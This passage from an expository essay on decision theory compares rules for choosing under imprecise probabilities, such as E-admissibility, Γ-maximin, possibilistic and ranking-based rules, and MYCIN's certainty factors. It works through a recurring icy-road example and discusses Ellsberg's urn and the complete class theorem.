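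Walley thought it reasonable to assume that random mixtures of options are available. In *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, Levi (1999) replies that they usually aren't, and that if every mixture had to be available, nobody could face a choice between just two options. Practical work tends to support Levi. In *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, an analysis of health decisions, Iskandar (2026) counts a random mixture as an option only if someone lists it as a strategy, because health programmes often can't randomise.

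Even with mixtures, the match depends on the boundary of the credal set. Suppose one hearer's probabilities of ice run from 0 up to but not including 7/60, and another's also include 7/60. For the first hearer, driving is better than the train under every distribution, so maximality and E-admissibility both require it. For the second, the two acts tie at 7/60, so both rules permit either. Γ-maximin treats the hearers alike, because the lower limit of driving's value is 3 for both. Whether two credal sets are operationally equivalent, meaning that they lead to the same choices, therefore depends on the rule. Schervish and colleagues give another example with three states, in which two credal sets differ in a single boundary point. Maximality permits the same acts for both sets in every problem, but E-admissibility does not.

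### Levi, Walley and Bradley

Levi argues that nobody should choose an act that is best under no distribution they still allow, just as nobody should judge a proposition true after ruling it out as impossible. He also complains that maximality ignores information about utilities. If the sure amount rises from 0.45 to 0.55, it becomes the best option when p is between 0.45 and 0.55, so E-admissibility starts to permit it. Maximality permits it at both amounts, because it rules out an option only if a single rival is better under every allowed distribution.

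The complaint is strongest if the chooser has one correct probability but can't identify it, because she then knows that one of the two bets is worth more than 0.45, though not which. Levi calls such a probability imprecise. He calls it indeterminate if she has no single probability to find. In that case nothing makes one bet better than the other, and it is less obvious that she must gamble on one of them. Levi still forbids the sure option, but here he relies on the analogy with belief.

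Bradley prefers maximality because E-admissibility permits the sure option when either bet is the only alternative, but forbids it when both bets are available. Bradley finds this as odd as a diner being willing to order steak when the only alternative is fish, or when it is chicken, but not when the menu has all three. Levi accepts the result because he thinks choosing an act commits a person only to its being best under some distribution, which may differ from one choice to the next.

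Maximality also gives awkward results in some cases. Suppose a coin's bias is completely unknown and there are two bets to choose from. The first pays £1 if the next toss lands heads. The second pays a penny for certain, plus £1 if the next ten tosses all land heads. The second bet is better only if the coin almost never or almost always lands heads. Maximality and E-admissibility both permit it because those biases are possible. Γ-maximin requires it because, in the worst case, the second bet pays a penny and the first pays nothing.

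Minimax regret rejects the ten-toss bet, but its rankings depend on which options are available. In the example with the event A, it ranks either bet above the sure 0.45 when only that bet and the sure amount are available, since the largest regrets are 0.20 for the bet and 0.30 for the sure amount. With all three options available, it selects the sure amount. Nehring (2009) defends this kind of dependence in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, arguing that a rational chooser who lacks probabilities should look for a robust act, and that an act's robustness depends on the alternatives.

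### The dispute over Γ-maximin

Schervish and colleagues prove that Γ-maximin, maximality and E-admissibility never require a set of bets that adds up to a Dutch book. If a combination of bets loses in every state, at least one of the bets has a negative expected value under any given distribution, and none of the three rules would have required that bet over not betting. Minimax regret can require a Dutch book. Suppose that exactly one of three events will happen, that each may have any probability from 0 to 1, and that a ticket paying £1 if a given event happens costs £0.40. The largest possible regret is £0.40 for buying a ticket and £0.60 for declining it, so a person who applies minimax regret to one ticket at a time buys all three and pays £1.20 to receive £1.

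Seidenfeld and his colleagues object to how Γ-maximin handles decisions made in stages. Suppose the hearer plans whether to drive or take the train, and a fair coin then determines whether she travels. If it lands heads, she follows her plan. If it lands tails, she stays at home with a ticket worth 60 if the road is icy and nothing if it is clear. Planning to drive is worth ½(10 − 60p) + ½(60p) = 5 under every distribution. Planning to take the train is worth 1.5 + 30p, which may be as little as 1.5. Γ-maximin therefore recommends planning to drive, although the ticket is the same under both plans. But if the coin lands heads, Γ-maximin recommends the train, and she would pay to change her plan. E-admissibility permits either choice both before and after the toss, so it never requires her to switch.

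Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, who derived Γ-maximin from axioms in 1989, think such a reversal can be reasonable. The ticket pays exactly when driving goes badly, so the plan to drive is a hedge, and the hedge is gone once the coin lands heads. *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* (Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2010), which they later wrote with two colleagues, develops this idea into a theory of two kinds of rationality. A choice is objectively rational if the chooser can convince others that it is right, and subjectively rational if others can't convince her that it is wrong. She can convince others that one act is at least as good as another only if this holds under every distribution. That leaves driving and the train unranked, although she still has to choose one of them.

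Gilboa and colleagues fill the gap with an axiom of caution. She must not prefer an uncertain act to a certain one unless she can show objectively that it is at least as good. Together with their other axioms, this yields Γ-maximin, so she takes the train. They admit that caution is demanding and that the resulting rule is extreme if the credal set represents hard evidence. They also consider requiring her final choices to ignore hedging. Under that requirement, she chooses by a single probability from the set, as a Bayesian would, but the evidence doesn't determine which one.

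Walley raised a related worry about someone who is offered a sure 0.45 in place of the bet on A, and later a sure 0.45 in place of the bet against A. If she follows Γ-maximin both times, she gets 0.90, although the two bets together would have paid exactly 1. Levi answers that a person who expects both offers should consider them together, and one who doesn't has no reason to blame herself. This helps a chooser who can foresee her decisions, but an expert system that answers one query at a time often can't foresee them.

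### Leaving the choice unmade

One objection to the screening rules is that they don't tell the hearer what to do. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) finds that a decision-maker who relies only on a credal set can't settle on an act, and that a forecaster who does so likewise can't settle on a report.

One reply is that this indecision accurately reflects the evidence. Levi held that it is "sometimes rational to make no determinate probability judgement" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*). In the doctoral thesis *Scientific Uncertainty and Decision Making*, which is partly about climate policy, Bradley argues that under severe uncertainty, rationality may do no more than rule out some options, and that optimising with poorly supported probabilities can lead to bad decisions.

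This is a good reply for an adviser. The hearer learns more from "Either is defensible, and it depends on how often Fred's careless remarks are right" than from "drive", including what to find out if she has time. A Bayesian adviser could give the same warning by showing how the recommendation changes with q, but would have to add it to the recommendation. The reply helps less once the hearer has to leave the house, because her credal set and the screening rule won't explain why she chose one option over the other.

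### Comparing a set of acts with one act

Suppose an experimenter compares this hearer, who uses E-admissibility, with a Bayesian whose probability of ice is 0.05. The Bayesian drives, while the hearer may drive or take the train. They agree if agreement only requires the hearer's permitted set to contain the Bayesian's act, but a rule that permits every act would then agree with every Bayesian. They disagree if they must permit exactly the same acts, as operational equivalence requires. No other Bayesian would match the hearer over a range of problems either, because as the train's utility varies, a Bayesian is indifferent at only one value, whereas the hearer may choose either act at every value from −2 to 10.

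The experimenter could add a tie-breaker. Levi allows a person to choose the E-admissible act with the highest minimum expected utility, and Walley allows the same test among maximal acts, which amounts to Γ-maximin. Under both rules the hearer takes the train, but in the example with the event A, Levi's rule selects one of the bets and Walley's selects the sure 0.45. Levi's tie-breaker also makes the choice between two acts depend on which other acts are available. It picks the sure 0.45 over the bet on A, but if the bet against A becomes available, the sure amount is no longer E-admissible and the bet on A becomes acceptable.

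Another convention is to keep a shortlist. *Regret-based budgeted decision rules under severe uncertainty* (2024) scores a set of acts by the most a person might lose because the acts outside the set are unavailable. Adding acts never makes the score worse, so someone has to limit the length of the list. With room for one act, the hearer's list contains only driving. The experimenter might instead report a range. If the road is icy on 5% of such mornings, driving is worth 7 and the train 3, so the hearer's rule scores somewhere between 3 and 7. Iskandar makes the same point about the value of information, which has no single figure under a rule that returns several acts until someone adds a convention for selecting or reporting.

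E-admissibility corresponds exactly to a group of Bayesians, one for each probability in the credal set. The rule permits an act if and only if at least one member of the group could choose it. This correspondence holds only for one decision at a time. With the same evidence on both days, the rule permits the hearer to drive today, when the train has utility 8, and take the train tomorrow, when it has utility 0. No single member could make both choices, because driving today requires a probability of ice of at most 1/30 and taking the train tomorrow requires a probability of at least 1/6.

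## What decisions follow from possibility measures, rankings and certainty factors?

Belief functions and credal sets both yield expected utilities, though only as a range, because their numbers can serve as weights in an average. Possibility degrees may not be usable in this way. Fred's report gives a clear road a possibility of 1 and an icy road a possibility of 0.2. These degrees are also plausibilities, because plausibilities form a possibility measure when the evidence all points in one direction, as Spohn (2017) notes in *Knightian Uncertainty Meets Ranking Theory*. But if the degrees are read only as an ordering, they mean only that ice is less possible than a clear road. A degree of 0.6 for ice would have meant the same, so using 0.2 as a weight in an average would be arbitrary.

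A decision rule that takes no averages can still compare a degree of possibility with a utility and keep the larger or the smaller. Uncertainty and utility must then be on a common scale, so that it makes sense to ask, for example, whether the road is more certain to be clear than the train is good.

### A pessimist and an optimist

Didier Dubois and Henri Prade proposed two such rules in 1995. Dubois, Prade and Sabbadin (2013), in *Qualitative Decision Theory with Sugeno Integrals*, a paper from 1998, give them as

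Pessimistic value(f) = min over s of max[1 − π(s), u(f, s)]

Optimistic value(f) = max over s of min[π(s), u(f, s)]

where π(s) is the possibility of state s, and utilities run from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best. The pessimist looks for the worst outcome, but a state can lower an act's value only as far as 1 − π(s), so nearly impossible states do little harm. The optimist looks for the best outcome, but a state can raise an act's value only as far as π(s). If every state is fully possible, the rules judge each act by its worst or its best outcome alone. *A Possibilistic Model for Qualitative Sequential Decision Problems under Uncertainty* (2013) applies both rules to decisions made in several stages.

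In the road example, driving has utility 1 if the road is clear and 0 if it is icy. For the pessimist, the clear state gives max(0, 1) = 1 and the icy state gives max(0.8, 0) = 0.8, so driving is worth the smaller value, 0.8. For the optimist, it is worth 1. The train is worth its own utility under both rules because its outcome is certain. Rescaling the original utilities linearly puts the train at 53/60, or about 0.883.

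| | Value of driving | Train at 0.883 | Train at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 0.8 | Train | Drive |
| Optimistic | 1 | Drive | Drive |

If utilities only rank outcomes, 0.5 represents the train as well as 0.883 does, since both lie between the utilities of the other two outcomes. The pessimist's choice therefore depends on more than the two orderings. *Qualitative Models for Decision Under Uncertainty without the Commensurability Assumption* (Fargier and Perny, 2013) gives a similar example, in which two utility scales that rank four outcomes identically lead to opposite choices.

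Dubois and Prade's theory takes the missing information from the chooser's preferences. It defines her certainty of an event as the value of an act that yields the best outcome if the event occurs and the worst if it doesn't. But in the road example, driving is that act for the event "clear", so asking whether the train lies above or below 0.8 amounts to asking whether she prefers the train to driving, which is what she wanted to know. She can get further only by comparing both with some other event, as Savage's hearer did with sequences of coin tosses. Dubois and colleagues call the common scale a "strong assumption", though they note that classical utility theory makes it too.

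### What the axioms exclude

Dubois and colleagues, like Savage, derive their rules from axioms about preferences between acts. They keep his requirements that preferences form a complete ordering and that the chooser prefer at least one outcome to another. They drop his sure-thing principle and weaken his third postulate, so that improving an outcome never makes an act worse but need not make it better.

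The pessimistic rule then needs an axiom saying that if the chooser prefers both g and h to f, she must also prefer m to f, where m is the act that yields the worse of g's and h's outcomes in each state. The optimistic rule needs an axiom saying that if she prefers f to both g and h, she must also prefer f to the act that yields the better of their outcomes in each state. Each rule also needs a weaker form of the other's axiom, which applies only when g or h has the same outcome in every state.

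These axioms are much stronger than they look. Suppose one ticket pays £1 if a coin lands heads, and another pays £1 if it lands tails. Most people would prefer either ticket to a sure penny. The pessimist can't prefer both tickets to the penny, because she would then have to prefer an act that always yields the worse of the two outcomes, which is nothing. The optimist can't prefer a sure 99 pence to both tickets, because he would then have to prefer it to an act that always yields the better outcome, which is £1.

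The rules are also coarse. If the hearer is offered free snow chains, the utility of driving on ice rises from −50 to −2, or from 0 to 0.8 on the linear scale. The pessimist still values driving at 0.8, so she is indifferent to the chains and still takes the train. With chains, the lower expected utility of driving under Fred's belief function is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 2 = 7.6, so someone using that rule would now drive. No Bayesian could match the pessimist here, because taking the train without chains requires a probability of ice of at least 7/60, while indifference to the chains requires a probability of zero.

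Dubois and colleagues intend their rules for one-off decisions, and they say that someone who averages is acting "as if the decision problem is faced repeatedly". In their example, the organisers of a lottery replace the prize, a trip to the seaside, with a less attractive trip to the mountains. Under Dubois and colleagues' approach, the new lottery is worth as much as either the old one or the mountain trip itself, whereas an expected-utility maximiser values it below both. But Savage's theorem applies to single choices, so the point about repetition gives the hearer no reason to be indifferent to free chains.

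### Utilities that are pairs

In *A Comparison of Axiomatic Approaches to Qualitative Decision Making Using Possibility Theory*, Giang and Shenoy (2013) object that, with no evidence about the road, a pessimist would consider driving as bad as if the road were certainly icy, and an optimist would consider it as good as if the road were certainly clear. Roughly speaking, each rule treats half of all lotteries as equally good. They also doubt that a person could say which of the two rules applies to her.

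Their alternative values each outcome by finding an equally good lottery between the best and worst outcomes. The outcome's utility is the pair ⟨λ, μ⟩, where λ is the possibility of the best outcome in that lottery and μ the possibility of the worst. At least one of the two must be 1. The scale starts at ⟨1, 0⟩, the best outcome for certain. It descends as μ rises until it reaches ⟨1, 1⟩, and then descends further as λ falls, ending at ⟨0, 1⟩. The pair for an act is

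λ(f) = max over s of min[π(s), λ(f, s)]

μ(f) = max over s of min[π(s), μ(f, s)]

After Fred's report, driving is worth ⟨1, 0.2⟩. The hearer takes the train if she rates it at ⟨1, 0.1⟩, and drives if she rates the train at only ⟨1, 0.5⟩. With no evidence, driving is worth ⟨1, 1⟩, which is better than certain ice and worse than a certain clear road. The pessimistic rule is the special case in which every outcome matches a lottery from the upper half of the scale, and the optimistic rule is the special case in which every outcome matches one from the lower half. A person's utilities therefore include her attitude to uncertainty, and she no longer has to choose between the two rules.

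This corrects the treatment of ignorance but not all of the coarseness. The chains still add nothing unless driving on ice with them is as good as a lottery whose worst outcome has a possibility below 0.2.

*Decision Making for Symbolic Probability* (Giang and Sandilya, 2012) extends the idea to a calculus that replaces numbers with symbols, some of which may not be comparable. An act's utility is again a pair, the support for the best outcome and the support for the worst. One act is at least as good as another only if its support for the best outcome is at least as high and its support for the worst at least as low. Suppose the hearer finds the train as good as a bet on a die that yields the clear drive on some faces and the icy drive on the others. If she can't compare how likely ice on the road is with how likely the die is to land on an icy-drive face, the theory leaves driving and the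 train unranked. When the symbols are ordinary probabilities, the rule reduces to expected utility.

### Degrees of disbelief

The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's ranking functions resemble possibility measures with the scale reversed, but the sizes of their numbers matter as well as the order. A rank is a whole number, or infinity, that measures how firmly a person disbelieves a proposition, with 0 for anything she doesn't disbelieve. The rank of "A or B" is the smaller of the ranks of A and B. The rank of "A and B" is the rank of A plus the rank of B given A. Spohn describes a way to measure ranks, up to the choice of a unit, by asking a person what she believes after various changes of belief. Unlike certainty factors, ranks therefore have an operational meaning that doesn't involve bets.

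A decision rule came later. Giang and Shenoy (2013), in *A Qualitative Linear Utility Theory for Spohn's Theory of Epistemic Beliefs*, adapt von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms to lotteries whose prizes have ranks in place of probabilities. The utility of an outcome is again a pair, consisting of the ranks of the best and worst outcomes in an equally good lottery. For an act,

Pair(f) = min over s of [rank(s) + pair(f, s)]

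with the addition and the minimum taken separately for each member of the pair. Where expected utility multiplies and then adds, this rule adds and then takes the smallest.

The resemblance is exact if ranks are orders of magnitude of probabilities. In base ten, a rank is the number of zeros right after the decimal point, so probabilities from 0.1 to 1 have rank 0 and those from 0.01 up to 0.1 have rank 1. The train is as good as a gamble with a 7/60 chance of the icy drive. Both outcomes of that gamble have rank 0, so the train's pair is ⟨0, 0⟩. If the probability of ice is 0.05, ice has rank 1 and driving gets ⟨0, 1⟩, which is better than the train's pair, so the hearer drives, as a Bayesian would. If the probability is 0.15, ice has rank 0 and driving also gets ⟨0, 0⟩. The rule then permits either act, though a Bayesian would take the train.

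Giang and Shenoy accept such losses because finer inputs may not exist. For example, a homeowner in an earthquake zone may believe that a quake of a certain intensity will strike but not have a probability for each intensity.

Spohn rejects reading ranks as tiny probabilities. He writes that he would stake his life on something almost certain, but not on most of his beliefs. He still tries out the decision rule on the example of an academic with a secure job who is offered a more exciting post that might lead to tenure. Assuming her present job has the pair ⟨0, 0⟩, she should accept if she believes that she will get tenure. Her employer then offers her a chance of promotion, and she believes in tenure to degree 2 and in promotion to degree 3. If promotion has utility 1, staying is worth the smaller of 3 and 1, so she should leave. If it has utility 4, staying is worth 3, so she should stay.

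Spohn finds this advice plausible but grants that the rule may give implausible advice in other cases. He is also disappointed that work on the rivals to expected utility has produced little beyond axioms. He knows of no one who has applied them to statistics or planning, and he can't see what the standard equilibrium concepts of game theory would become under them.

### Doing without a common scale

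Comparing acts state by state avoids the common scale. Under what Fargier and Perny call a lifting rule, act A is at least as good as act B if the event that A does at least as well as B is at least as likely as the event that B does at least as well as A. Driving does better if the road is clear and the train does better if it is icy, so the hearer would drive whenever she thought a clear road more likely than ice, even if driving on ice had a utility of −50,000.

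With ordinary probabilities, this rule can also produce cyclic preferences. If three states are equally likely and three acts yield a good, a middling and a bad outcome in rotation, each act beats the next in two of the three states. Requiring complete and transitive preferences rules out such cycles. But Fargier and Perny prove that, if there are at least three outcomes of different value, the most plausible state then decides every choice between acts that differ in that state, and the other states only break ties. Dubois and colleagues describe the methods that do without a common scale as "either indecisive or very risky".

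### Acting on the best-supported hypothesis

Certainty factors came with working conventions that had the same weakness. The simplest is to act on the hypothesis with the largest factor, as Heckerman did in an experiment comparing calculi. Suppose a program gives influenza 0.9 and bacterial meningitis 0.1. A doctor following this convention would treat the patient for influenza, although untreated meningitis can kill and antibiotics cost little.

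The hypothesis with the largest certainty factor may not be the most probable one because, as Horvitz and Heckerman stress, a certainty factor measures a change in belief. If evidence raises the probability of one hypothesis from 0.01 to 0.3 and that of another from 0.6 to 0.65, MYCIN's original definition gives the first a factor of about 0.29 and the second 0.125.

MYCIN avoided the worst of this by working with a cluster of leading hypotheses. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter by its developers, concedes that there would be reason to doubt the largest factor if the program had needed a single best diagnosis. Many of MYCIN's tests ignored anything with a factor of 0.2 or less. The developers added this threshold to avoid pointless questions and computation, not to judge which risks were worth taking.

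According to the same chapter, most certainty factors mixed probability with costs and benefits. One rule suggested treating burned patients for the bacterium *Pseudomonas* and left out several other organisms that can infect burns. *Pseudomonas* is often fatal and resists most common antibiotics, so the rule-writers gave it extra weight to make sure the program considered it. This may have led to good prescriptions, but it fixed the trade-off between likelihood and harm in advance, whatever the risks of treatment for a particular patient. Anyone who converted such a factor to a probability and then applied a table of utilities would also count the danger twice. Heckerman concluded that certainty factors had none of the advantages he saw in decision theory.

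Fuzzy memberships fit the convention even less well. Wise and Henrion describe systems that attached them to propositions and rules, much as MYCIN attached certainty factors, and passed the resulting strengths to a conclusion. A program can act on the strongest conclusion, but the strength need not measure how likely the conclusion is to be true. The possibilistic rules do use memberships, because the pessimistic value of an act is formally the necessity of a fuzzy event. But in those rules the membership is the degree to which an outcome is satisfactory, so it serves as a utility.

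## What do choices that break the Bayesian axioms say about probability?

Suppose the supporters of each rival calculus settled on one decision rule, which would give Wise and Henrion the agreed theory of decision that was missing in 1985. Their argument implies that every state of uncertainty would then correspond to a probability that leads to the same decisions. This is true within a single decision problem under fairly mild conditions, but for many rules it stops being true as soon as the same person faces a second problem.

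### A probability for one problem

Suppose a problem has finitely many states and acts, and the chooser can also choose among the acts at random with known chances. If no such mixture has a higher expected utility than act f in every state, then f has the highest expected utility under at least one probability distribution over the states.

With two states, the proof can be drawn as a graph. Suppose a chooser can bet on an event A, bet against it, or take a sure 0.55. Each option can be plotted by its utility if A happens and its utility if A doesn't. The bets are the points (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the sure amount is (0.55, 0.55). Random mixtures of the three fill the triangle between them. The points that are better than the sure amount in both states lie above and to the right of it. This region doesn't overlap the triangle, so a straight line can separate the two, and its slope gives a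 probability. The line at 45 degrees gives A a probability of one half, which makes the expected utility 0.55 for the sure amount and 0.5 for each bet.

With more states, the separating hyperplane theorem does the work of the ruler. Two convex sets that don't overlap always have a flat surface between them. So there are weights w(s), not all zero, such that

Σ w(s) · c(s) ≤ Σ w(s) · b(s)

for every mixture c and every point b that beats f in all states. No weight can be negative, because raising b's utility in that state far enough would then push the right-hand side below the left. Dividing the weights by their sum turns them into probabilities. And since b can be as close to f as we like, no mixture has a higher expected utility than f under those probabilities.

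The argument doesn't apply to a sure 0.45, because tossing a fair coin between the two bets beats it in both states.

In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald proved a result of this kind, the complete class theorem. The acts in his theorem are statistical procedures, which turn data into decisions. A class of procedures is complete if, for any procedure outside it, some procedure inside is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. Under suitable conditions, the procedures that are optimal for some prior probability, called Bayes procedures, form a complete class. *Characterization of the Minimal Complete Class of Decision Functions* (Wald and Wolfowitz, 1951) treats the finite case.

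*Aggregation of Pareto optimal models* (2021) gives a separating-hyperplane proof and notes that in infinite problems the Bayes procedures may not form a complete class, for example if the set of states is not compact. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) therefore also allows limits of Bayes procedures, and *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals* (2021) restores the match between admissibility and Bayes optimality by allowing infinitely small prior probabilities.

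The theorem applies even to people who don't think like Bayesians. In *Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty*, Kuzmics (2017) points out that a follower of Wald may have preferences that conflict with expected utility and still always choose as if maximising it. This is true even of someone who judges each procedure by its worst case. But the chooser must be able to randomise and must then stick to the result. A Γ-maximin chooser, who ranks acts by their lowest expected utility over a credal set, may pick the sure 0.45 if she cannot randomise, and then even that single choice does not maximise expected utility under any probability.

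### Two choices that no probability fits

After Fred's report, a Γ-maximin chooser whose probabilities of ice run from 0 to 0.2 takes the train. A Bayesian would do the same if her probability of ice was at least 7/60, or about 0.117. The same Γ-maximin chooser then has a choice between a sure 0.5 and a bet that is worth 10 if the road is icy and nothing if it is clear. In the worst case ice has probability 0 and the bet is worth nothing, so she takes the 0.5. A Bayesian would do that only if her probability of ice was at most 0.05.

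No single probability of ice is consistent with both choices, though many are consistent with each one alone. Her evidence and her rule are the same in both decisions, but the rule, Γ-maximin, uses the highest probability of ice when ice would hurt her and the lowest when it would help her.

The theorem seems to promise a match, so it helps to see what happens if she makes both decisions at once. Suppose the utilities simply add up. Taking the train and the sure 0.5 gives her 3.5 in either state. She could instead take the bet on ice and roll a die, driving if it lands on six and otherwise taking the train:

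- If the road is clear, this plan is worth 10/6 + 3 × 5/6, or about 4.17.
- If the road is icy, it is worth −50/6 + 3 × 5/6 + 10, also about 4.17.

The plan beats her two separate choices in both states, so Γ-maximin now selects it. The plan also fits a single probability, because a Bayesian who gives ice a probability of exactly 7/60 is indifferent between driving and the train and prefers to take the bet, so she could choose the plan too. Treating the two problems as one therefore restores the match with a probability by changing what the Γ-maximin chooser does.

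Greinecker and Kuzmics (2022), in *Limit Orders and Knightian Uncertainty*, found the same pattern in financial markets. In their example, an asset will be worth either 1 or −1, and a risk-neutral trader may buy or sell one unit. A Bayesian has a single price below which she buys and above which she sells. A Γ-maximin trader whose probabilities for the value 1 range from 1/4 to 3/4 buys below −0.5, sells above 0.5, and stays out of the market in between. No single probability fits her staying out at both 0 and 0.2, because a Bayesian would stay out at 0 only if her probability were 1/2 and at 0.2 only if it were 0.6.

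But a trader can also place a limit order, which fixes in advance what she will do at each price. Suppose prices between −1 and 1 are equally likely and carry no information about the asset's value. An order to buy below 0 and sell above it then earns 1/8 more on average than the cautious trader's usual pattern, whether the asset is worth 1 or −1. Greinecker and Kuzmics prove that, in their more general model, a single better order always exists unless some Bayesian with the same attitude to risk could choose the trader's order. Economists have used aversion to ambiguity to explain why people trade so little, but this result limits that explanation to traders who decide after they see the price.

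The hearer would therefore have to plan all her decisions together, as one enormous problem, to be sure that a single probability fits them all. This is close to applying Savage's theory outside small worlds, which he called preposterous.

### Ellsberg's urn

The classic example of choices that fit no probability comes from Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone draws one ball, and the chooser can win $100:

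| Bet on | Red | Black | Yellow | Lowest expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | 0 | 0 | $33.33 |
| Black | 0 | $100 | 0 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | $100 | 0 | $100 | $33.33 |
| Black or yellow | 0 | $100 | $100 | $66.67 |

Most of the people Ellsberg asked preferred betting on red to betting on black, and also preferred betting on "black or yellow" to betting on "red or yellow". If probabilities guided them, the first preference would mean that red was more probable than black, and the second would mean the opposite, since yellow adds the same probability to both bets.

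These preferences violate Savage's sure-thing principle. The bets on red and black both pay nothing if the ball is yellow. If both paid $100 on yellow instead, they would become the other pair of bets, so under the principle the preference should stay the same.

Ellsberg needed more than one choice to reveal a violation of Savage's axioms. Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2022), in *An Ellsberg paradox for ambiguity aversion*, cite a proof that no single choice can do so unless the observer already knows something about the person's preferences. For example, preferring to bet on red rather than black is consistent with the axioms if the person thinks that fewer than 30 balls are black.

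As Ellsberg stressed, the choices are still deliberate and orderly, and a simple rule such as Γ-maximin describes them, as the last column of the table shows. An observer who knows that someone follows this rule can learn a good deal about her beliefs. She will pay nothing for the bet on black, so her lowest probability for black is 0. She will pay a third of the prize for the bet on "red or yellow", so her highest probability for black is 2/3. These bounds exactly match what she knows about the urn.

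The statistician Cedric Smith worked out a general method of this kind in the same year. *Leonard Savage, the Ellsberg Paradox, and the Debate on Subjective Probabilities* quotes Smith's example of a man who will bet at 2 to 1 on sun against rain, and at 1 to 4 on rain against sun. The man regards sun as between two and four times as probable as rain, and his choices don't narrow the range further. No one can make a Dutch book against him.

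But an observer can't read off an interval without knowing which decision rule the chooser uses. The rule Ellsberg proposed in 1961 takes a weighted average of an act's lowest expected payoff and its expected payoff under a best-guess distribution. Suppose the best guess is 30 balls of each colour and gets a weight of one quarter. The bet on black is then worth $8.33 and the bet on "red or yellow" $41.67. An observer who assumed Γ-maximin would conclude that the chooser puts the probability of black between about 8% and 58%, although the chooser may know no more about the urn than anyone else.

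### The dilemma for translation

Wise and Henrion therefore need another premise, about which choices the theory recommends, to get from an agreed decision theory to a match with probability. If those choices satisfy Savage's axioms, a probability could have produced them. The choices recommended by Smets's pignistic rule satisfy the axioms as long as the evidence and the list of states stay fixed. We can then ask whether the matching probability, 0.1 for ice after Fred's report, is a good number to act on, but using the belief function instead of that probability makes no difference to these decisions.

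If a rule recommends choices that break the axioms, as Γ-maximin does, there may be no single probability that reproduces them all, and any conversion to one will then misrepresent some choices. The Γ-maximin chooser takes the train and refuses the bet on ice. A Bayesian who gave ice a probability of 0.15 would take the train but accept the bet, and one who gave it 0.03 would refuse the bet but drive. Conversion is therefore easiest for rules that recommend what a Bayesian would choose anyway, and it fails for rules whose choices no Bayesian would match.

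Only some violations have this effect. A program that distinguishes only "icy" and "clear" violates Savage's sixth postulate, which requires finely divisible states, but it can still choose by a probability. A rule that leaves some acts unranked violates completeness, but one such rule, E-admissibility, corresponds in each problem to a group of Bayesians. Violations of the sure-thing principle are more serious because they rule out a single probability even for someone who has a definite preference between every two acts.

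A Γ-maximin chooser can also match a particular Bayesian in some decision problems but not others. If every available act is at least as good on a clear road as on an icy one, the worst case is always a probability of ice of 0.2, so she agrees with a Bayesian who assigns ice that probability. If every act is at least as good on ice, as opening a stall to sell grit would be, she agrees with a Bayesian who is certain that the road is clear. The difference might never show in a program that only advises motorists. It would appear as soon as someone used the same program to advise the grit seller, or a motorist who could insure against ice.

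### Mistakes or reasonable choices

Strict Bayesians see choices like Ellsberg's as errors to correct. The statistician Dennis Lindley held that uncertainties can combine only by the rules of probability, according to the summary of his views reprinted in *Dennis Lindley's "Philosophy of Statistics"* (2012). *The distinction between inference and decision* (2016) gives the usual reason, which is the version of the sure-thing principle that Savage's businessman followed when he decided to buy before the election.

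The decision theorist Howard Raiffa turned this principle against Ellsberg's subjects in 1961. Let a fair coin decide which pair of bets is available:

| Plan | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First | Bet on red | Bet on "black or yellow" |
| Second | Bet on black | Bet on "red or yellow" |

Someone with the usual preferences likes the first plan better if the coin lands heads, and also if it lands tails. But whichever ball is drawn, each plan wins on exactly one side of the coin, so both give a 50% chance of $100 and neither is better. Ellsberg replied that the new problem had left out information that mattered in the old one. Put in terms of hedging, his point is that the coin protects the chooser against an unlucky mix of black and yellow balls, and she doesn't have that protection when she faces one pair of bets alone.

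Savage, who is usually placed firmly on Lindley's side, called his own violation of the axioms in Allais's problem an error, but he was less certain about Ellsberg's problem. Ellsberg listed him among those who deliberately broke the axioms when tested in 1958, and Savage never denied it, even privately. In a letter to de Finetti, quoted in *Leonard Savage, the Ellsberg Paradox, and the Debate on Subjective Probabilities*, he allowed that there "may be a grain of truth" in Ellsberg's position. He told another critic, the economist William Fellner, that his own assumptions were unsatisfactory in some ways but he didn't know how to build a mathematical theory on more realistic ones. De Finetti defended the theory more firmly, but he told Ellsberg that expected utility was "not a moral law" and that people could have reasons not to follow it, because the mathematics leaves out many things they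 care about.

The best argument for violating the axioms is that people sometimes have no basis for the probabilities the axioms require. *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?* (Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler, 2009) gives the example of a health official deciding whether to add a vaccine to the standard set for newborn babies. The vaccine prevents deaths from a virus but also causes some, and nobody knows how likely a baby is to die from either the virus or the vaccine. The official could satisfy every axiom by picking two probabilities and maximising expected utility, but could not defend a decision based on invented numbers to bereaved parents.

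Gilboa and his co-authors argue that rationality requires more than coherence, and that beliefs also need support from data and reasoning. Someone who is certain that smoking is harmless, and stays certain whatever the evidence, can still satisfy all of Savage's axioms. The two requirements conflict when there isn't enough support for any single probability. Even then, Gilboa and his co-authors find the sure-thing principle very attractive and don't claim that breaking the axioms is fully rational. They conclude that there may be no perfectly rational choice, only more and less rational ones.

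They also think some violations are easier to excuse than others. In another of Ellsberg's examples, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour they bet on. Showing that this breaks the sure-thing principle requires defining states by the colours drawn from both urns, although the chooser will see a ball from only one. The argument then relies on the event that the two colours differ, which she can never check. It also requires preferences over 16 conceivable acts when only four are available. An entrepreneur who opens a business in one industry likewise never finds out how she would have done in another.

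The argument from justification applies well to Fred's example, since the hearer has no data on his careless remarks. But it also counts against Γ-maximin. If she can't justify a probability of 0.1, she can't justify acting as if it were 0.2 on the road and 0 in the betting shop. Even the limits of her credal set depend on the assumption that ice was as likely as not before Fred spoke. The argument shows that she has little evidence, but not that she should be cautious.

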